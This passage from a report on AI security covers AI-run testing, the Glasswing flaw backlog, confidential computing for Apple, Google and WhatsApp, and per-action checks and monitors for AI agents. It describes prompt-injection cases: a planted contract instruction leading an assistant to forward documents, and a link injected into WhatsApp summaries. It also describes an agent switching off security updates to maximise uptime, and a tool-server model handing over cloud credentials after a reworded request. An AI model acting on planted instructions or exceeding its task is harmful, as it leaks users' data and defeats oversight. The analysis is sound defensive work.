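None of these studies compared different testing intervals, so they cannot show whether testing four times a year finds more problems than testing once. Cost used to be a major factor in deciding how often to test. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) puts an AI-run test of a practice company network at $72 to $112, and estimates that a junior tester would cost $1,200 to $2,400 for similar coverage. At $112 each, weekly AI-run tests would cost about $5,800 a year. However, the practice network is deliberately easy to break into, and neither price includes fixing the problems found.

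Practitioners are sceptical of AI testing tools. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a survey by Cobalt, another seller of penetration tests, which also found that the share of organisations relying only on AI for testing fell by 20 percentage points. *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that more than three-quarters of professionals said their AI scanners had missed critical flaws. This is weak evidence, because a scanner that missed one flaw counts the same as one that missed a hundred, and human testers miss many too.

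The cases do give reasons to test after particular events. SAP's first repair failed within two weeks, so companies should test after every major repair. A new model server, a new tool for an assistant or a change in how customers share machines can also open a route for attackers that did not exist at the last test. A company could use frequent AI-run tests to catch simple mistakes and save human testers for these changes.

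### The backlog of AI-found flaws

More testing improves security only if someone fixes the flaws it finds. The clearest numbers come from Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, part of Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. The software includes the Linux kernel and the web server nginx, which many AI services run on, and Firecracker, which cloud providers use to separate customers' programs.

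Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked as fixed on 2 November. Another 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers without being marked fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

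Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number, 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, or 12%. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains, Anthropic counts every flaw with a fix released by the maintainers, while VulnCheck counts only ledger entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's number is the better measure of repairs, because a released fix protects users who install it even if nobody has updated the ledger. VulnCheck also compares its 217 fixed entries with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, which makes the repair rate look far worse than it is, since maintainers cannot fix flaws nobody has reported to them.

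On 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a copy of its statement posted by Openwall (2026). Over the next 164 days, it reported about 21 more flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three a day. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Many of the reports were recent, so some repairs were probably under way.

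Checking the findings takes much of the time, and Anthropic calls human review the step that limits its pace. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. That rate does not measure the unreviewed findings, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving the checking to people who are often volunteers.

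The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. Claude's severity ratings are also unreliable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, so a team that followed its ratings would treat almost all of them as urgent. The maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical.

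VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in showing that raw findings need sorting. Its own count is also somewhat reassuring, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. But attackers can use AI to search the same software, and they have more time to find a flaw that goes unpatched for months.

Sending maintainers fewer reports may help get a larger share of them fixed. KIberblick runs its own AI-assisted search, checks every finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports across 15 projects. The projects and flaws may have been easier than Anthropic's, so the careful checking may not explain the whole difference.

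## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: the client checks the server

Most online services verify their users, but users have to trust the server. At the insurance company, the gateway verifies the claims analyst and her laptop, but she cannot tell whether the server that processes her question also keeps a copy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The device verifies the server's hardware and software before sending a request, and sends nothing if a check fails.

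### Why the server has to read the request

End-to-end encryption hides a message from the company that carries it, but a model needs readable text to produce a summary. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, would in theory avoid this problem. *PCC* (2024), an early look at Apple's design by the security firm Trail of Bits, says the method does not yet scale to language models. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), an assessment of Google's similar service by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues for the security company NCC Group, says current methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

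The text therefore has to be readable inside the server, and its privacy depends on what else can happen there. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes several ways an ordinary service can leak it. An update may add logging that records user data by accident. A load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers, may save thousands of requests while staff look for a fault. An administrator repairing a server may copy private data along with everything else. Users have no way to check a company's promise that none of this happens.

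### From startup to deletion

Apple built its own servers for the service, with the same kinds of security hardware as an iPhone. They protect a request in six steps:

1. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software, producing a short value that changes if anyone alters the code. The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add more while it is running.
2. Apple publishes the measurements of every release in a public log. Anyone can detect an attempt to remove an entry.
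3. The server sends the user's device signed evidence of its measurements, backed by a certificate for a key in its chip. This is attestation.
4. The device compares the measurements with the log and encrypts the request for matching servers only. The load balancers in between do not have the keys to read it.
5. The server deletes the request after answering. It also chooses a new disk encryption key at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.
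6. Administrators have no remote shell, the usual tool for typing commands on a distant machine, and no debugging mode. They receive only a fixed set of logs and statistics that Apple has reviewed in advance.

| Step | What it establishes | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Measured software | The server runs one particular release, unaltered | Apple's chip measures correctly |
| Public log | Apple cannot secretly use a special release for one user | Somebody examines the releases |
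| Signed evidence | The measurements come from a genuine server | Nobody has extracted the chip's key |
| Encryption to approved servers | Nobody along the way can read the request | The user's own device checks properly |
| Deletion | A later break-in finds no old requests | The release has no flaw that leaks them first |
| No administrator access | Staff cannot log in and look around | The permitted logs contain no user data |

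A matching measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. Researchers have to examine the release to find that out, and Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish it. A release with a hidden flaw could therefore handle requests for up to 90 days before outsiders can inspect it. The log still discourages deliberate cheating, because Apple could not remove the evidence afterwards.

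### Hiding who is asking

Apple also plans for an attacker who physically takes over a server and reads the requests it is processing. It tries to prevent that attacker from targeting a particular user. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address from Apple, and a single-use credential proves that the request is legitimate without identifying the sender. The device encrypts each request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it.

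Suppose an attacker controls one of 1,000 servers and requests are spread evenly. A user who sends 100 requests has about a 10% chance of reaching the attacker's server at least once. The attacker would read some strangers' requests but could not target a particular politician's. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could send more traffic to the compromised server, but only by doing so for all users. Apple says that statistical checks can reveal this.

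Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and inspects the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Users cannot repeat these inspections, so they still rely partly on Apple's promise about the hardware.

### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for features on users' devices. Meta's Private Processing does the same for AI features in WhatsApp, where Meta cannot normally read messages. Meta announced it in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (April 2025). WhatsApp added message summaries in June, at first in English in the United States (Dataconomy, *WhatsApp will now summarize your missed chats*, 2025).

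| | Apple, in its own data centres | Google | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that run the model | Apple's | Google's | Nvidia's, with AMD processors |
| Who checks the server's evidence | The user's device | Google's internal systems | The WhatsApp app |
| Public record of software | Tamper-evident log | Published list of fingerprints | Log kept by Cloudflare |
| What outsiders can inspect | Every production release | At launch, only what Google showed its auditors | Programs, but not models or their standing instructions |

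Google's phone encrypts data with a key built into its software, according to Anderson and colleagues, and does not examine the server's evidence itself. A Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers that another Google system, Borg Prime, has approved. A rogue administrator would have great difficulty getting around both systems, but Google as a whole could do so by having Borg Prime approve a server that copies user data. Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable because Google also designs the chips, and they know of no commercially reasonable protection that Google left out.

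Apple also designs its own chips, so its users face the same limit. But an Apple device compares the evidence with a public log, which would make a dishonest release easier to discover. When Google launched its service, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could verify the components. Google said it planned to add outside verification in later versions.

WhatsApp's checks are closer to Apple's. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that the app contains AMD's root key and the key Cloudflare uses to sign log entries. The app rejects servers whose software is unlisted, expired or withdrawn. Meta issues a new list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each list is valid for 24 hours, so an attacker could use an old list to hide a withdrawal for at most a day.

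Cloudflare's log is simpler than Apple's. It does not use a Merkle tree, a structure that lets anyone prove that an entry is present and that nobody has rewritten the history. Users therefore depend more on Cloudflare's honesty.

### Audits of WhatsApp and Google

The security companies Trail of Bits and NCC Group examined WhatsApp's system before launch. Trail of Bits's report is *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), and NCC Group's is *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025). NCC Group also carried out the review of Google's service.

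| Audit | Period and effort | Findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hess and colleagues, WhatsApp | February 2025, 12 engineer-weeks | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 not fixed |
| Bakos Lang and colleagues, WhatsApp | First half of 2025, 115 person-days | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |
| Anderson and colleagues, Google | April to September 2025, 100 person-days | 11: 3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational | All reported to Google, with several fixes in progress |

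These counts do not show that Google's system is safer. Google's auditors left the AMD platform out of scope, where Hess and colleagues found many of WhatsApp's worst faults. The auditors also spent 15 of their 100 days on the public report. For some checks, they had to rely on Google's word or on what its staff showed them. For example, they watched by screen share as Google crashed three programs to show that no copy of the programs' memory was saved.

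Several of WhatsApp's faults let an attacker pass attestation with a compromised server. In Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the company explains how:

- The server loaded a file of settings after the hardware had measured its software. A malicious insider could have used the file to load extra code, and the measurement would still have matched. Meta now restricts what the file may contain.
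- The server accepted descriptions of its own hardware from the host machine without measuring them. An attacker could have described a fake device with access to protected memory. A new startup program now checks these descriptions.
- The app accepted the security patch level that the AMD firmware reported for itself. Old firmware under an attacker's control could have claimed to be up to date. The app now compares the number with AMD's signed certificate.
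- The evidence contained nothing tied to the current connection. Someone who broke into one server could have stolen its evidence and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. The app now sends a random number, and the server has to include it in the signed evidence.

The faults were in how Meta used attestation, and a test that only confirmed that the system accepted legitimate servers would have missed them. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, in which testers supply false or damaged input and check that the system rejects it.

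The two WhatsApp audit teams also disagreed about severity. Hess and colleagues rated the patch-level fault high, while Bakos Lang and colleagues rated it low. Both teams also seem to have examined the same settings file. Bakos Lang and colleagues noted that someone could change network addresses in it unnoticed, which they considered a low risk, while Hess and colleagues found that it could load malicious code. A company that hired only Bakos Lang and colleagues would have had less reason to fix these problems quickly.

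Trail of Bits writes that Meta patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but Meta only partly fixed two of the eight high-severity findings. One concerned which AMD chips the app accepts. The other was that outsiders could not rebuild the server software from public source code and confirm it matched the published version. The eight findings Meta left unfixed were all low-severity or informational.

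### Timing, length and collusion

Encryption does not hide when a user sends a request or how large it is. Google's service issues an anonymous token in one place and accepts the request in another. If only one person is using the service at the time, an insider who can see records of both steps can match them. Anderson and colleagues call timing attacks the most prominent privacy risk in the system, since a lone insider could try one with little chance of detection. Google considers the risk low because so many people use the service at once, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). That argument is weaker for someone who regularly uploads unusually large documents, because the size helps identify their requests.

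The relays help only if their operators do not cooperate with the AI provider. Google uses Cloudflare and Fastly as relay operators, and WhatsApp uses Fastly. Anderson and colleagues think a court order is the most likely reason Google and a relay company would combine their records. They expect Google's planned public evidence about its server software to make even this detectable.

### What attestation leaves out at WhatsApp

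An approved server whose measurements all match can still run a model that someone has misled. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe a person who joins a WhatsApp group late and cannot see earlier messages. The newcomer posts an instruction for the model to put a link in its summary, and a member who clicks the link sends the earlier conversation to an outside website. Meta fixed this problem, and the auditors considered the remaining danger small because the model had no access to sensitive functions.

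Meta has since given some features access to web search. When a user asks the assistant about recent events, the model can write a search query, which leaves the protected server in plain text and passes through Meta's ordinary systems to a search company. Meta limits each prompt to five queries of 100 characters, a total of 500 characters, which is too short for a long conversation but long enough for a name, an address and a diagnosis. Users can see the exact queries and turn search off. The 2025 audits covered message summaries, so their reassuring findings on prompt injection do not apply to web search.

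### Apple and outside researchers

Apple invites researchers to test Private Cloud Compute without hiring them. It publishes the server software and tools that run a version of it on an ordinary Mac. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reported rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws. Many more people can look for flaws this way than under a fixed contract, but nobody is obliged to cover the whole system, and a researcher who finds nothing has little reason to publish.

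Trail of Bits called Apple's design "exceptional" in June 2024, but it was judging the plans, before anyone could test the finished service. Ernst & Young later examined Apple's controls from May 2025 to April 2026 over the system that prepares the servers for use, and the results appear in Apple's *SOC 3* (2026). The examination is useful evidence about the hardware inspections that users cannot repeat, but, like LiteLLM's certificates, it does not replace an attempt to break in.

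### Three parties on a rented machine

Confidential computing is the general name for hardware that protects data while a program is using it, even from the machine's owner. Apple first built its service on its own chips, but most organisations would have to rent this protection from a cloud company.

Suppose the insurer wants to use a software company's private model on rented graphics processors. The software company does not want the cloud company or the insurer to copy its weights. The insurer does not want either of the others to read its claims. The cloud company has to protect its other customers from whatever the two of them run. A rented machine could satisfy all three as follows:

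1. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine, an isolated system whose memory it encrypts with a key that the cloud company cannot read.
2. The virtual machine verifies signed evidence from the graphics processor and opens an encrypted connection to it.
3. The software company checks the evidence for both and releases the key that decrypts its weights.
4. The insurer checks the same evidence and sends its question.

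Unlike the owner of an ordinary inference server, the cloud company cannot read the decrypted weights from the machine's memory. A flaw in the inference program could still expose the weights and the claims. The cloud company still needs strong separation between customers, because encryption hides attacks as well as customers' work.

The insurer would also like to inspect everything that handles its claims, while the software company wants to keep its model secret. Meta has the same conflict with WhatsApp's users. It keeps its models and their standing instructions private and publishes only their fingerprints, which let users confirm that a model has not changed but not how it behaves. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest depositing the private models and instructions with a third party, who could show what the server had been running if a dispute arose.

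Nvidia's H100, the graphics processor in WhatsApp's system, does not encrypt its memory, and a model spread over several H100s sends data between them unencrypted. Meta argues that the packaging and high speed of these connections make them hard to tap. Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors can encrypt the connections. The WhatsApp server at first did not verify the graphics processor's evidence, which was one of the high-severity findings that Meta fixed.

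### Attacks with physical access

Confidential computing is much weaker against someone who can open the machine. In 2025 researchers demonstrated physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's technology. Hess and colleagues note that AMD's protection is not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks, such as tampering with memory or disturbing a chip to cause errors. A company renting a server therefore still relies partly on the cloud provider's guards and locked cages.

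A physical attack on one chip can also affect people far away. At the time of the audit, WhatsApp's app accepted evidence from any genuine AMD chip of the right type, so an attacker could have extracted the signing key from a chip in a private laboratory and used it to sign false evidence for a fake server. The attacker would still have needed a way to direct WhatsApp traffic to that server, which is easier for an insider at Meta than for an outsider.

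Meta now publishes a list of the chips it uses. Hess and colleagues consider this a partial fix because Meta cannot fully prove that nobody tampered with a chip before it was recorded. They recommend records of who has handled each chip and seals that show whether someone has opened a server.

Apple announced in June 2026 that Private Cloud Compute would also run on rented machines in Google's data centres, according to *Apple Just Made the Case for Confidential AI* (Shaik, 2026). These machines use Nvidia Blackwell graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that any component that could leak user data needs evidence rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. An attacker who stole a key from one vendor's chip could therefore not pass off a fake server as real with that key alone. Apple also keeps a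 permanent record of every machine in the Google fleet.

The second vendor matters especially because Google owns the machines and makes one of the security chips. Apple also applies its rules on public inspection and administrator access to the software beneath the virtual machine, so it doesn't rely on the virtual machine's isolation alone. An ordinary cloud customer could hardly demand that the underlying software follow such rules.

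### Speed and availability

These protections also make a service slower or more expensive. WhatsApp's server discards its intermediate results after each request, so it reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, it processes 27,500 tokens over ten turns, 5.5 times the 5,000 it would process if it kept its results. The delay grows by a smaller factor because a model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text.

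Meta also switched off a processor feature that runs two tasks on one core, accepting a loss of speed because information might leak from one task to the other. However, it kept a version of the encryption library OpenSSL with a known low-severity flaw because the newest version was significantly slower. Meta said it knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in this system.

By late 2026 WhatsApp users could export a report of what they had sent to Private Processing, together with the server's signed evidence. Apple began previewing its service on Google's machines in the summer, while it was still adding protections. It promised to publish all the software that runs there, give researchers access to live servers, and release an updated security guide later in the year.

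## Google's Beyond Zero: checking each action of an AI agent

Apple's servers can prove which software they run, but not that the model is doing what its user asked. This gap matters more when the model can take actions as well as answer questions. Valente and Zalewski proposed Beyond Zero in 2026 as the successor to Google's BeyondCorp. It checks each action by a person or an AI agent, not just access to an application.

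### Valid credentials, unwanted actions

Suppose the insurance company lets its claims assistant send emails, and a repair garage's contract contains a hidden instruction to forward other contracts to an outside address. The assistant reads the instruction while answering the analyst's question and follows it. This attack is called prompt injection. Every access check passes because the analyst is allowed to read the contracts and the assistant is allowed to send emails.

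Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six agencies from five countries wrote in May 2026, describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might switch off security updates because they require restarts.

Valente and Zalewski blame part of the problem on "ambient authority", where an agent receives all its user's permissions, often more than the user needs. The analyst may be allowed to read 10,000 contracts but open only ten a day. The unused permissions do little harm while she works by hand, but an agent could use all of them in an afternoon.

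### Rules below, reasoning above

In Beyond Zero, each decision covers a single operation on a single resource, such as exporting one customer's file. The same policy applies whether the request comes from a web page, another program or an agent's tool. The design has four parts:

1. An AI system prepares background facts from personnel records, project assignments and the company's documents. They cover each person's job, the human responsible for each agent, the sensitivity of each document, and what people are currently working on.
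2. A second component collects events, including access logs, signals from laptops, and agents' prompts, plans and tool calls.
3. A reasoning engine allows, denies or challenges each action. Its fast checks compare the prepared facts with policy while the request waits. Its slower checks look for patterns, such as a person opening 500% more files than their colleagues.
4. A challenge asks for something before the action can proceed, such as a written reason, the touch of a security key or a manager's approval. A containment withdraws some or all of the person's access, and in some cases only the security team can restore it.

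Fixed rules form a "floor" that applies to every request. Above them, the reasoning engine adds friction when an action looks unusual or risky.

The background facts have to be ready in advance because it would take too long for a language model to study the company's organisation chart during each request. *Zanzibar* (2019) describes the permission system behind Google services such as Drive and YouTube, which applies fixed access lists. The system handles millions of requests per second and answers 95% of them in under 10 milliseconds. Beyond Zero can come close to such speeds only if the AI has finished most of its work before the request arrives. As a result, a prepared fact can be out of date, for example if the analyst moved to another team this morning.

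In one of Valente and Zalewski's scenarios, the engine uses events from outside the request. Someone logs in as an experienced system administrator, looks up basic questions about the system in another window, and then rapidly attempts a series of risky operations. The engine stops the operations and asks for a touch of the security key, which a thief with only the password cannot provide. A real administrator who has just taken over an unfamiliar system might look just as suspicious, but would lose only a few seconds touching the key.

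### SalesGenie and the planning document

Valente and Zalewski's main example is an invented agent called SalesGenie, which is allowed to read sales reports. An employee gives it a task, and it tries to open a highly sensitive planning document in Google Drive.

1. The older, application-level check finds that the agent and the employee both have valid certificates and may read sales reports. It allows the access.
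2. Beyond Zero looks up the background facts. The employee works only on financial services customers in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other material unrelated to that work. The document has the highest sensitivity label, and normally only the strategy and finance teams use it.
3. A policy requires a matching work assignment for documents with that label. The employee has none, so the engine issues two challenges. The employee must confirm that they wanted the agent to open the document, and the team that owns it must approve.
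4. A slower analysis examines the employee's recent activity and may find signs of an attempt to take data out of the company. When the employee fails the challenges, the system contains them. In most cases no human makes that decision.

The example somewhat favours the new design. Permission to read sales reports should not give access to a planning document, and correctly set ordinary document permissions would have stopped SalesGenie. The insurer's document store already makes this check. In step 3, a fixed rule decides the outcome using labels prepared by AI. The example therefore supports using precise rules and well-labelled data more strongly than it supports letting an AI judge requests as they arrive.

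The first challenge would help against prompt injection. An employee who asked for a summary of last month's sales would probably refuse when asked to confirm access to a secret planning document. The challenge would help less if the planted text asked for something close to the employee's normal work.

### No published measurements

Valente and Zalewski do not report a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the delay per request. Adkins and Ramamoorthy wrote in Google's *Going Beyond Zero* (July 2026) that early internal prototypes and deployments were improving the detection of access abuse, but they gave no figures. They promised further papers with data from the implementation, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

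InfoQ reports that Valente and Zalewski have both since left Google. It also quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational" and points out that Google has not built all the components. Other companies face an extra obstacle because they rent much of their software. If a supplier offers only one permission for a whole application, customers cannot approve or refuse individual actions inside it.

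### An identity for every agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend more conventional measures. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and prove it over mutual TLS whenever it contacts another agent or a service. A trusted registry lists the agents and their roles. The system refuses any agent or key not in the registry, and staff regularly compare the registry with the agents running. A central policy decision point allows or denies each action.

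Separate identities matter because, if ten agents share one key, the security team cannot tell from the logs which of them approved a payment, and cannot cut off one without stopping the other nine. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts. An intruder who takes over the agent later can use the old approval, just as a dismissed analyst can use a token that hasn't expired.

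An agent's identity does not show whether it is acting for the right person. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual job. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that somebody with fewer privileges manipulates. Checking each payment would help only if the check covered more than the agent's identity, for instance whether the company had ordered the goods.

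The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Under this advice, SalesGenie should not have access to secret planning documents. The agencies also suggest considering whether simpler automation would do, or whether the task is needed at all. But the same guidance recommends human approval for agents' high-stakes actions, so the agencies seem to expect that many organisations will use agents for riskier tasks.

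Some of these controls are already on sale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes products that Google announced in April 2026, including a cryptographic identity for each agent, a registry, and a gateway that applies policy to connections between agents and tools. Another feature uses a language model to help spot unusual behaviour.

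Valente and Zalewski want the industry to agree on a standard way to label every request with the agent, the person controlling it and the task. The task is the hardest of these to supply. Without it, the insurer's decision point can confirm that the assistant is allowed to send email, but not that this email is related to the analyst's question.

### Tool servers open to anyone

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers the tools and lists them on request, with descriptions that a model or an intruder can read. The first version of the protocol had no login. A revision in March 2025 added OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account on another service without learning the password, but a server can still run without OAuth.

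Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of these servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected candidates from the search engines FOFA and Shodan and kept the 7,973 live servers that responded correctly to the protocol's opening message. A manual review of 100 found one mistake. Of the 7,973, 40.55% offered their tools without any login, 29% required a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth.

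Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records at a company that had intended the server for internal use. The researchers do not give the size of this sample, so readers cannot estimate from it how many of the 3,233 open servers hold real data.

A login can also be faulty. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. They could not test 316 others because of strict company access controls, so the 119 may be less well protected than the rest.

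Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that about 42% of the exposed servers Wiz examined returned real data to an anonymous caller, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system behind them. Wiz does not say how many servers it tested. About one in six cloud environments that use MCP had at least one exposed server.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so the share that was open may be lower. Measured the same way, the share without OAuth in Zhou and colleagues' study would be about 70%. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers in one run were gone three days later. A company that lists its tool servers once a quarter would therefore miss many of them.

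The total number of servers is uncertain. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started collecting this data only on 24 April, so much of the increase may come from its scanner finding services that were already online. It classed 687 of the 12,520 as offering control of the underlying system, based on the names of their tools and without running them. Padilla gives the same number, 687, for tools that can run system commands, counted across a much smaller set of servers, so the two figures may not be independent.

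The sources also differ on which protocol version exposed servers use. Wiz found that nearly all used the original version, which has no login, and sees this as part of the explanation. Censys found that 89.4% used the March 2025 version. A server can adapt to the version a caller proposes, so both results may partly reflect which version each scanner proposed.

Automatic scanners offer little help in deciding which MCP servers to fix first, because they can flag almost all of them. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, a result the study's authors considered unreliable. Schipper's scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

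An open tool server also lets a stranger bypass any per-action check at the company's gateway, so the server has to refuse calls that did not come through the gateway.

### Watching an agent on a supercomputer

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) study agents on supercomputers, where many users share storage and machines. A hijacked agent there has its user's full permissions and can hide stolen data in its ordinary encrypted traffic to a language model. Their system, AEGIS, checks whether the agent's behaviour fits its task. They call this behavioural attestation, whereas Apple's attestation concerns the software on a server.

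Before an agent starts, it gets a profile listing the files it may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, how much data it may send and whether it may share files with other agents. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent does and sends signed evidence to a central verifier every second. The verifier compares the evidence with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, the system can slow the agent down, block its access to shared files, pause its job, or end the job and cancel its credentials.

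AEGIS detected all four types of attack that Li and colleagues tried on a real machine, in three trials each. The median time to detection was about half a second, and the verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's capacity. In one of the attacks, one agent left data in a shared folder and another sent it out. Neither agent looked suspicious alone, so a monitor that examined each one separately missed the attack.

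Half a second is fast enough to interrupt the theft of a large model but can be too slow to stop the theft of a password. At 10 gigabits per second, an agent could send 625 megabytes in that time, or 0.125% of the 500-gigabyte model in the insurer's example. The test attacks sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. In three of the four cases, this equalled everything the same attack sent in a separate laboratory run, so the data had probably all left before the alarm. Pausing the job after detection would also take some time.

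AEGIS raised no alarms during 42 harmless actions in six workflows. With so few actions, this result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. The researchers took real measurements on a single test machine and simulated larger systems.

The profile is also a weak point, because AEGIS treats anything the profile permits as safe. A language model can draft the profile from a description of the task, but Li and colleagues say high-security systems still need a person to review it.

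### Language models as decision makers

Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) go further in *Agentic-ZTA* and let language models make the access decision. They built a simulated military network in which drones, vehicles and command posts from several nations request data from each other. A coordinating agent in NIST's policy decision point consults specialist agents on matters such as identity, certificates and known threats. If any of these core specialists refuses, the process ends. Otherwise, further agents examine matters such as the device's condition and the data policy.

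Each specialist returns a trust score and a confidence, both between 0 and 1. The system then calculates a weighted average:

Trust = sum of (confidence × score) ÷ sum of confidences

The request succeeds if the result reaches the threshold for that part of the network, which is 0.85 for classified data. In Roy and colleagues' example of a harmless request, four agents each give a score of 1.0, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95, so the result is 1.0.

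Now suppose the last agent gives a score of 0.4, with its confidence still at 0.95. The result is 0.83 and the system refuses the request. If the agent had reported a confidence of 0.5, the result would have been 0.89 and the system would have allowed the request. Access to classified data can therefore depend on a language model's self-reported confidence.

Roy and colleagues tested the system on 160 invented requests, half of which it should have allowed. They also expressed the same policies in ordinary fixed rules.

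| | Language models | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 152 | 160 |
| Wrongly allowed | 3 | 0 |
| Wrongly blocked | 5 | 0 |
| Time for one decision | 46 to 134 seconds | 0.0007 seconds |

The published breakdown of correct decisions does not quite add up to 80 requests of each kind, but the error counts are consistent. The models ran without a graphics processor, and better hardware should make them much faster, but they would need to be several thousand times faster to match *Zanzibar*'s 10 milliseconds.

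Roy and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules did better, but argue that language models can explain their decisions, adapt when a policy changes and handle threats that no rule covers. They could not test this last advantage, because the existing rules already covered every request. They also did not test prompt injection. A core specialist's veto is supposed to stop a compromised agent from granting access alone, but all the specialists use the same model, Llama 3.1, so text that misleads one might mislead the others too.

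### What fixed rules can contain

A Hacker News critic quoted in InfoQ's report on Beyond Zero called non-deterministic access controls a terrible idea, writing, "Zero trust is deterministic. AI is non-deterministic." Valente and Zalewski's answer is the floor of fixed rules. If the reasoning engine can only add restrictions, an attacker who fools it still faces every rule that would have applied without it. In the insurer's case, fooling the engine would let the stolen contracts go out by email, but they would have gone out without Beyond Zero too.

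That answer is convincing only if the AI cannot weaken the floor of fixed rules, but the design lets it do so in two places. The fixed rules rely on labels that an AI prepares. If it labels a secret planning document as ordinary, perhaps because text inside the document misled it, the rule for highly confidential data does not apply. Valente and Zalewski also suggest that a mature system might skip security key requests when the risk seems low, so an attacker who fools the system about the risk could avoid that check. A company could avoid both problems by having people confirm the labels on its most sensitive data and by never letting the engine relax a rule.

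The engine is a natural target because it reads agents' prompts and plans, which may include the same planted text that misled the agent. Wiz found a tool server where a language model, with no fixed rules to back it up, was the only control on what callers could do. The model refused a direct request for cloud credentials but handed them over when the researchers reworded it. Limiting the server's own permissions would have left the model with nothing valuable to hand over.

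Challenges bring a person into the decision. If the analyst only has to touch a security key, the system confirms that she is at her desk but can't tell whether her assistant is following her wishes. She is more likely to notice the theft if the system asks whether she wants to send 40 contracts to an unfamiliar address.

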